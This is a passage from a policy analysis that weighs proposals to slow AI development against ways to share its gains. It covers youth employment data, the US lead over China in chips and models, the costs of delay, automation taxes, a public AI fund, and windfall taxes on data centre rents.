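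The model describes changes that take decades, but AI may spread much faster. Faster spread would strengthen the case for delay if it pushed many workers into financial trouble at once, and would weaken it if so many occupations changed together that displaced workers had no other jobs to move into.

### What AI has done to employment so far

Recent studies find fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI but no general loss of jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower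 than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline is largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and there is none where they use it mainly as an aid. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the companies grew by about 6%.

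Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

A relative gap can also exaggerate job losses, because displaced workers may move into less exposed occupations. Meng and Chen (2026) mention this problem in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* If two occupations employ 100 people each and five move from the exposed one to the other, the exposed occupation has 95 people and the other 105, a gap of almost 10%, though nobody is out of work.

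Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the industries and states most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which is surprising if AI was the main cause, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

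Rising interest rates are another possible cause. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to them. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford researchers who conducted the payroll study replied that interest rates poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. But Meng and Chen found in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier recessions left a similar pattern, so a weak job market can produce it without AI.

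Studies comparing companies that did and did not adopt AI have conflicting results, even though this comparison should give a clearer answer. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research on American companies by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger. They found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in companies that adopted AI, mainly because these companies hired fewer juniors.

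Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also found a decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. They linked the surveys of Danish workers mentioned earlier to official records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%. They asked workers directly about AI, whereas the American researchers inferred adoption from job advertisements that mentioned AI skills. The Danish data are therefore a better measure of who used AI, but they end in December 2024 and reveal little about the far more capable agents that companies use now.

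More recent unemployment figures show no sign of a crisis either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's household survey for June to August 2026 and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed did not change the result. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank, calculated that even if every job lost among young workers highly exposed to AI had left someone unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

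But existing studies that found no effect can rule out only a sudden collapse in employment, not a sizeable loss. Meng and Chen point out that Americans used generative AI for only 4% to 6% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their total working hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would be roughly 2% lower, a loss of about three million jobs. Meng and Chen re-estimated two of the studies and concluded that the data were too imprecise to rule out even a loss of that size.

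There is some evidence that AI displaces young workers, but national figures do not yet show that workers are being displaced faster than they can adjust. Supporters of slowing down can reasonably answer that these figures arrive late and reflect weaker models than those now on sale, though their argument still rests on forecasts.

If AI is behind the fall in youth hiring, many of the proposed protections would not help the people affected. Severance terms, limits on dismissal and rules requiring human drivers in trucks mainly protect people who already have jobs. Graduates who can't find work would gain more from a slower spread of AI or from a public jobs programme such as Casar's. Beraja and Zorzi's model is a poor guide to their situation, because it covers workers whose existing occupations are automated, and its later generations lose slightly when automation slows.

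## What slowing could cost: rivals and lost benefits

A slowdown would have drawbacks even if the extra time made AI safer and helped workers adjust. Besides a recession, critics mostly fear that China would take the lead and that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. ITIF president Daniel Castro (2026) raised both objections on the day Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence ban. "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," he wrote.

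The argument from competition has three premises:

1. China would not slow down if the United States did.
2. China would then catch up and take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers that slowing avoids.

### Whether China would keep going

China already has something close to approval before release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a government security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones under this system, which is evidence that checks before release don't necessarily cripple a country's AI industry. But officials look mainly for forbidden political content, and the rules do not limit training.

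In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would keep some technology in the country, but Chinese companies could go on improving it, so the controls would not slow development either.

China has acknowledged the dangers of AI without accepting limits on AI development. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed American-backed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, Forkast reported. Those principles are at odds with Sanders and Casar's aim of having every country help prevent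 superintelligence.

China may not be aiming for superintelligence. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the House committee on competition with China that Chinese policymakers are focused on using AI and are not trying to achieve AGI (Chan (2026)). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus partly to constraints on the industry, so the goal could change if those constraints eased. Individual companies also have their own goals, and DeepSeek's founder has said his is AGI.

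In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China would not slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the US and China. Two prominent Chinese experts on AI governance, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, took part in an event held by Senator Sanders in 2026. Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) attacked Sanders for the event. The experts' attendance shows that Chinese experts will discuss the risks, but they could not commit their government to anything.

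On this evidence, critics are probably right that China would not stop just because the United States did, but it might still agree to a deal. Hal Brands, a foreign policy scholar, argued in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a slowdown is possible if Washington makes a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

### How long the American lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each model with downloadable weights, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index of AI progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days.

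Other estimates are longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models from all countries at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimated that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

| Estimate | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 93 days | The best Chinese open-weight model with public proprietary models |
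| Mozilla | 4.4 months | Open models from any country with closed ones |
| AI Futures Project, cited by Gan | 4 to 8 months | The leading country with its closest rival |
| Scher and colleagues | About 6 months | Time for a Chinese company to catch up after an American pause |
| Hoover Institution | 6 to 9 months | American laboratories with Chinese ones |

Raschka's figure probably understates the full lead, because laboratories may have private models that reach a score long before they release one that does. All of these leads are also less secure than they look, because a rival that steals an American model's weights can close the gap overnight.

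China could take longer than six months to close a six-month lead. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year if the leader halted, and Gan's 12-month deadline comes from that estimate. The estimate is plausible because companies that are behind can learn from the leader's models, and a halted leader releases no new ones. Once Chinese laboratories caught up, they would also have to make each further advance themselves, with far fewer chips.

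### The gap in compute

According to Wang and to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China. Individual sites show a similar imbalance. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

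In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of Colossus 2. The range of error is 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

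If the data centre moratorium froze Colossus 2 at its present size, a Chinese site would need 3.8 doublings to close the fourteenfold gap. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a Chinese site would catch up in a little over two years. But Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, and at that pace catching up would take about six years.

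Several things could shorten the US lead over China. China is building power stations quickly, and Yew and Wen argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) that abundant electricity could help it narrow the gap. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at one million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 12 times what Horinger has, with a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

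CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes a more basic objection, that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match American models. CSIS thought China could do so when the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. The argument is weaker now that Colossus 2 is more than ten times that size and CSIS expects a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, but it still matters for a short race. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If three equal Chinese laboratories pooled their chips, that advantage would nearly disappear.

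### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* warned that authoritarian governments could soon use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power among nations. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* adds that the race has no clear finish and even a brief difference in capability can have lasting consequences. If so, losing the lead for a year could cause harm that regaining it would not undo.

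The reply is that a model nobody can control is dangerous whichever country builds it. An American government that rushes to stay ahead may prevent Chinese dominance and still lose control of its own systems. But if Chinese laboratories kept going, an American halt would remove only the danger from American models, which is why Castro said a ban would do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks. His claim is too strong, since the American models are the most capable and rivals copy them, but a halt by one country certainly provides less safety than a joint one.

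Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 points. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is a fifth as bad as the catastrophe should narrowly favour the pause, because the 20-point increase is then as bad as a 4-point increase in the chance of catastrophe. If China's own progress cut the safety benefit to 3 points, the same person should oppose the pause.

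### Halting alone, halting together and slowing within the lead

The objection that slowing down would let rivals gain ground is strongest against a halt by one country. A halt that takes effect only if rivals join avoids most of this problem, provided that governments can verify compliance. A slowdown shorter than the American lead may narrow that lead without letting any rival overtake the United States.

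| Measure | Type of slowdown | Likely effect if China continues |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban | Permanent halt by one country, with a duty to seek agreements | China could eventually build what American companies may not |
| Pause on advanced models | Halt by one country until a new department has rules | The lead survives only if the rules arrive within about a year |
| Data centre moratorium | Halt by one country to new compute, while training continues | The advantage in compute shrinks over several years |
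| 90-day approval before release | Slowdown shorter than the lead | Small, if laboratories can use new models internally while they wait |
| Human-in-the-loop rules and gain sharing | Little or no slowdown in development | Small for frontier models, larger for their use at work |
| Draft treaty | Halt conditional on others | The United States gives up its lead but so does everyone else |

None of the worker-centred bills makes an American halt depend on what China does. Casar answers that the country should pursue international agreements as it did during the Cold War, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. Congress could make that answer more convincing by adding a condition to the pause, such as letting it lapse if intelligence agencies found a Chinese laboratory within three months of the frontier.

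Short delays can also add up. A laboratory that must wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next loses a six-month lead after two models, unless its rivals slow down too.

Parrack nevertheless thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its lasting advantage is in chips. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when the models are equally good. An American laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, then match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest to serve customers. He also argues that going slower may lose little time overall, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

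His case depends on the United States continuing to build data centres while it limits research, so it is a much stronger argument for Amodei's kind of pacing than for Sanders's moratorium. The moratorium would let laboratories race with the chips they have and would freeze the one advantage that takes China years to match.

If Chan is right about China's aims, the race may be more about using AI than inventing it. Rules such as requiring a driver in every truck would then hurt competitiveness, a drawback that critics of a training pause tend to overlook.

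### Whether the export ban answers the objection

The moratorium bill's main defence against a Chinese lead is its ban on chip exports, which would work fairly well for a year or two. Huawei makes about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). American sales, which a strict ban would prevent, could fill much of that gap. CFR calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

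Smuggling would not bring Huawei much closer to Nvidia. One of Huawei's worst shortages is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

But all these comparisons depend on Nvidia continuing to sell chips. Under the bill, Nvidia would lose most of its market for AI chips, at home and abroad. Huawei's much smaller output would then add to China's compute while hardly anyone added to America's. The memory shortage is also easing, with Nvidia's supply advantage expected to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

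The ban covers hardware, so Chinese companies could keep renting chips already in foreign data centres. But it would stop much of the expected growth in this rental capacity, because the data centres' owners could not import more American chips.

The bill's most serious weakness here may be its treatment of allies. The United States needs the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from China. The export ban would cut those countries off from American AI chips, giving them a reason to stop cooperating. Exempting allies that enforce the controls would make the ban more effective against China, but it would let American companies build in those countries what they could not build at home.

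The export ban therefore delays a Chinese lead but does not prevent one. The delay allows time for negotiation, but if negotiations fail, the United States gradually loses its advantage while the moratorium continues.

### What a year of delay costs

Castro expects more capable AI to speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. Delay would only postpone most of these gains, but patients who die before a treatment arrives never benefit from it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, six million more people would die for each year of delay.

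Under the plan that starts with a year of safety research and keeps all spare compute for safety, customers would receive nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would still lose only 13% of the value of five years of AI services. They would lose 4.1% under a milder version that starts with 7.5 months of safety research, but that version works only if the research is as productive as Gan assumes.

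The 13% is so low because the monthly value of the services grows quickly in the model. It rises with the square root of compute, which doubles every six months, so the value doubles every year even before counting improvements in the AI models. The first 30 months therefore contain only about 15% of the five-year total. If the monthly value stayed constant, losing those months would mean losing half the total. Over two years instead of five, customers lose all of the value. The model also doesn't include the risk that a laboratory without customers would run out of money.

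Whether such a loss is worth bearing depends on the danger avoided. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models this tradeoff. In its main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. Society can use AI for a while and then stop. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best time to stop is after 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years. Over that period, consumption grows to 55 times its starting level, and the total risk of extinction is one in three.

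That result depends on how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. If its value falls faster as income rises than the result assumes, as many economists think, the best stopping time drops to 4.5 years and the accepted risk to about 4%.

The same model can be used to estimate when a delay is worthwhile. With the first assumption, a year without growth lowers well-being by 0.10 out of 6, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 1.7 percentage points. With the second, a smaller cut is enough. Delay does more harm when medical gains are included, because the lives AI saves and the lives it endangers count in the same units. But even in the example of six million deaths a year, the loss is 0.07% of people now alive, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage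 points.

The case for delay is much stronger if we also count people who do not yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would accept that conclusion as a guide to policy.

These calculations favour delay only if it reduces the danger; otherwise patients lose benefits and nobody is safer. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that they would not withdraw existing models or specialised medical ones, so a slowdown would delay only the additional benefits of stronger general models. In medicine, those benefits may be smaller than critics expect as long as clinical trials, rather than ideas for drugs, are in short supply.

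### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

Some critics argue that a pause would make AI more dangerous later. Chips and research ideas would accumulate during the pause, and companies would then use them to build models far more capable than any that people had learned to control.

If the largest data centre kept doubling in power every seven months, it would be 3.3 times as powerful after a one-year pause and nearly 11 times after two. If researchers also made each unit of compute twice as effective every year, the first big training run after a two-year pause would use about 43 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Laboratories would normally have trained several models over the course of that increase, and learned something from each about the next.

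These figures are probably too high. Companies that could not train stronger models would have less reason to buy chips, and researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. But demand for existing models would continue to pay for some new data centres, so a pause on training alone would still leave a stockpile of chips.

The pause in Sanders's superintelligence bill would stop large training runs but let companies add chips. His data centre moratorium would stop most of the chips from accumulating but would not restrict research, and when it ended, builders could fill new sites with newer, much better hardware. Together, the two bills would limit both chips and large runs, but not the ideas that come from small experiments. The draft treaty restricts research as well, but if it collapsed, monitored data centres full of chips would remain.

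The more practical remedy is to control how a pause ends. In Gan's plan, the extra chips make the restart safer because the laboratory returns to its old pace and uses the spare compute for safety research. To ensure this, the law would have to limit how fast models could improve after the pause, for instance by raising the cap on training runs in steps. Neither of Sanders's bills does this. The superintelligence bill would let the new department attach such limits to the charters it grants, but under the moratorium bill, builders could resume at full speed unless the later laws that ended the halt restricted them.

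## Where slowing and sharing help or hinder each other

One programme can both slow AI and share its gains, but several current proposals use a single policy tool for both goals, and the tool then advances one while undermining the other.

### Reasons to join the two aims

Legislators can offer to lift a halt in exchange for the industry's support for a sharing law. The moratorium bill in the U.S. Senate would stop construction until Congress had passed legislation that, among other things, shared the industry's wealth. Suppose the halt costs a cloud company $3 billion a year in lost profit and a sharing law would cost it $1 billion. The company would then have a financial reason to support the law to get the halt lifted.

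But the bill also requires product approval and environmental rules, so a company that agreed only to sharing would gain nothing. Congress could strengthen its bargaining position by lifting part of the halt for each law it passed. Construction might then resume before anyone had dealt with the dangers of stronger models, which would be a bad outcome for people who support the halt for safety reasons.

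Slowing could also give governments time to build institutions before the gains arrive. Norway tried this with oil. In 1974 its government called for a "moderate pace" of extraction, and politicians settled on a ceiling of about 90 million tonnes a year. Production did not reach that level until the late 1980s, when the government allowed production to exceed the ceiling. Norway passed the law creating its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. The ceiling was so high that it probably did little to slow extraction, and Norway's success owes more to early taxes and state ownership.

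The United States has hardly begun to build such institutions. The Trump administration has made 30 investment deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including one with Intel. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, sees no rules that would direct income from AI shares to people whom AI harms. Congress could write those rules without halting AI development, but this would be easier before the shares become much more valuable.

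Workers who share in the gains may also resist automation less. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American West Coast stopped fighting new machinery in exchange for early retirement and guaranteed pay, towards which employers paid about $5 million a year. East Coast dockworkers have received royalties on containers since about the same time, but they still went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation. This is probably because they must work a minimum number of hours to collect the royalty, so they would lose it if machines took their jobs. Sharing therefore reduces resistance mainly when it continues after the job ends. When resistance does fall, automation speeds up, which helps Khanna's programme more than Sanders's.

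### Why a tax that stops automation raises no money

A tax such as Casar's can both slow job losses and fund a jobs programme, but the more it deters automation, the less money it raises, because a company that decides not to automate pays nothing.

Suppose employers could automate 10 million tasks a year, with savings spread evenly from zero to $20 a task. They will automate only the tasks that save more than the tax, so the number automated falls in a straight line as the tax rises and reaches zero at $20. If the tax is *t*, and *T* is the tax that stops all automation, employers automate a share 1 − *t*/*T* of the tasks. Revenue is proportional to *t*(1 − *t*/*T*), which is greatest when *t* is half of *T*.

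| Tax per task | Tasks automated | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 million | $0 |
| $5 | 7.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $10 | 5 million | $50 million |
| $15 | 2.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $20 | None | $0 |

Raising the tax slows automation. It also increases revenue until the tax reaches $10, after which revenue falls. At $10, the government collects half of the $100 million that full automation would have saved. Employers keep a quarter, and the remaining quarter is never saved because people still do the tasks that would have produced it.

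Real adoption may not fall in a straight line as the tax rises. If most savings are as large as the insurer's $22.40 a claim, adoption will hardly change until the tax approaches that amount, and will then collapse. Casar's starting rate is far below the rate that would raise the most revenue, but it would rise with unemployment. If it passed that point during a slump, revenue would fall just as more people needed the jobs programme.

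The economist Jan Tinbergen showed in 1952 that a government with two targets generally needs at least two policy tools. Congress could set an automation tax purely to control the pace of automation, and fund the jobs programme from a tax that does not depend on AI, such as Khanna's wealth tax. The programme would then have steady funding however much automation slowed. But people who had no part in automation would pay for its effects, and politicians would lose the popular argument that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause.

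### The state as owner and regulator

Sanders's public fund would combine the two aims. According to his Senate office, it would pay dividends and give Americans "the ability to slow" AI down. The bill would reserve three of the commission's seven seats for an expert in AI safety, an expert in managing large funds and a representative of labour, according to a U.S. Senate summary. These members would often have different priorities.

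Slowing AI would usually reduce the dividend, which depends on the fund's market value. If the commissioners delayed a dangerous model and share prices fell by 10%, each American's yearly payment would fall by about $103.

The Cato Institute (2026) warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company the government partly owns. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, cite the rescue of General Motors and Chrysler as a precedent for political interference, since the government's stakes exposed both companies to lobbying over dealership and plant closures. But lobbying against closures puts local jobs ahead of profit, so the case does not show that a state shareholder always favours profit. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* predicts that companies would shift from pursuing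 technological breakthroughs to placating politicians, which might slow them down.

Norway's oil industry offers better evidence. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security) that Norway's dependence on oil companies has inhibited its climate policy. Although the state owns two-thirds of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, it has taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991 and enforces strict safety rules. But governments of both left and right have kept offering companies new areas to explore. Norway has therefore regulated how companies produce oil much more readily than how much they produce. If AI follows the same pattern, safety tests would survive public ownership more easily than a pause in development.

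Alaskans have shown how strongly voters can defend a dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising much larger payments. The state budget now also relies on the fund, Schena notes, so legislators have their own interest in its returns. However, the fund invests around the world, so a limit on Alaskan drilling would barely change the next dividend. Sanders's fund would own only AI companies, so voters would feel the cost of a slowdown much sooner.

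Congress could reduce this conflict by keeping the fund apart from the regulator. The fund would hold non-voting shares, and a separate agency with heads on fixed terms would make safety decisions. Congress could also base the dividend on the fund's average value over five years, much as Alaska's traditional formula averages its own fund's income. A 10% fall in share prices would then cut the first year's payment by about $21 instead of $103.

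Non-voting shares would not give the public the direct control that Sanders wants, and voters who received dividends could still press Congress to weaken the agency. Taxing AI companies instead, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer, only partly solves the problem, because a government that depends on AI taxes also loses money when AI slows. Norway collects more from oil through taxes than through ownership in most years.

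### Scarcity profits for existing data centres

A freeze on construction makes existing data centres more valuable. Their owners could then collect part of the wealth that Sanders wants to share, because his moratorium bill does not tax it.

Recent rents for AI chips show how much their owners gain from a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A company that rented out 100,000 of these chips around the clock would collect $569 million more a year at the higher price. A different index, based on actual transactions, stood at $2.74 by mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). That month the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% (Scott,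 *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026).

Moratoria did not cause most of this shortage. More than 300 local bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts of data center capacity, while 38 gigawatts were due to come online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis attributes the higher rents to soaring demand for AI agents and to expensive memory, which delayed new servers. It also estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers stopped paying. If so, a national halt could push rents far higher.

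Singapore is a closer test because its government did stop construction. It paused new data centres in 2019, after approving 768 megawatts of them in five years, up from 307 in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*. iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that prices rose from 2020 and that less than 2% of capacity was vacant by 2022. Developers moved projects to nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, which probably limited the price increase. Sanders's export ban would block most such moves by American companies, at least for AI chips.

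Rents for data centre space are less clear evidence, because advertised prices are a poor measure of its value when hardly anyone can find space to rent. The property firm CBRE (2026) found a vacancy rate of 1.4% in the main North American markets in mid-2026. Asking rents for sites of 3 to 10 megawatts had risen 8.3% in six months. But for larger sites, regional figures from CBRE (2026) show no increase in Silicon Valley or in Hillsboro, Oregon, two of the tightest markets, because so few deals took place.

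The gains would also be uneven. Owners with short contracts could raise rents soonest. AI laboratories often lock in large amounts of compute for four or five years, so they would keep paying the old price while newcomers paid the new one. This could protect the largest laboratories from competition. A halt would also weaken Congress's bargaining position, because a company that profits from the halt has less reason to accept a sharing law to end it.

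A windfall tax during the moratorium would recover much of this money. If Congress took 75% of any H100 rent above $2.35 an hour and the rent rose to $4, the tax would be about $1.24 an hour per chip, or $1.08 billion a year from 100,000 chips. A halt makes sharing easier in this respect, because the usual objection to windfall taxes is that they discourage investment, and this one could not discourage construction that was already illegal.

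The tax would be harder to run than this example suggests. Google and Meta use many of their own chips and pay no rent on them, so officials would have to estimate what the rent would be. Investors who expected Congress to repeat the tax might build less after the moratorium ended. Revenue would be unpredictable. The United States introduced a windfall tax on oil in 1980 and expected it to raise $393 billion, but oil prices fell and the tax raised about $80 billion. A government that earned money from scarcity would also have a reason to prolong the moratorium.

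### Paying a worker the machine does not need

Requiring a human worker reduces the saving that a sharing law would divide. In the trucking example, requiring a driver who may rest while the truck drives itself removes 59% of the saving from driverless operation.

Hauling freight 1,000 miles a day now takes two ordinary trucks and two drivers, who cost $500 each. One driverless truck could do the same work for $850 less. The table compares ways to use the savings.

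| Arrangement | First driver receives | Second driver receives | Saving left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless truck, no protection | $0 | $0 | $850 |
| One driver required in the truck | $500 | $0 | $350 |
| No driver required, half pay for both | $250 | $250 | $350 |
| No driver required, 70% pay for both | $350 | $350 | $150 |

A mandate costs $500 a day, protects only one of the two drivers, and requires him to spend his days in a truck that may be able to run without him. The law could instead use the same money to give both displaced drivers half pay and leave them free to take other jobs. The West Coast dockworkers made a similar bargain when they accepted machines in return for guaranteed pay.

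Paying displaced workers raises its own problems. Someone must decide who lost a job to automation and how long the payments last, and young people who had hoped to become drivers would receive nothing. Brookings points out that replacing income does not replace the purpose, dignity and social connection that people find in work. Removing a person who catches dangerous mistakes also makes the system less safe. A brief review by a person can therefore be worth keeping, and it leaves most of the saving to share.

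Replacing the mandate with payments would also remove most of its slowing effect on automation. If the haulage company gave both drivers half pay, it would save as much as under the mandate. But it would no longer have to recruit drivers for its new trucks, so it could automate faster.
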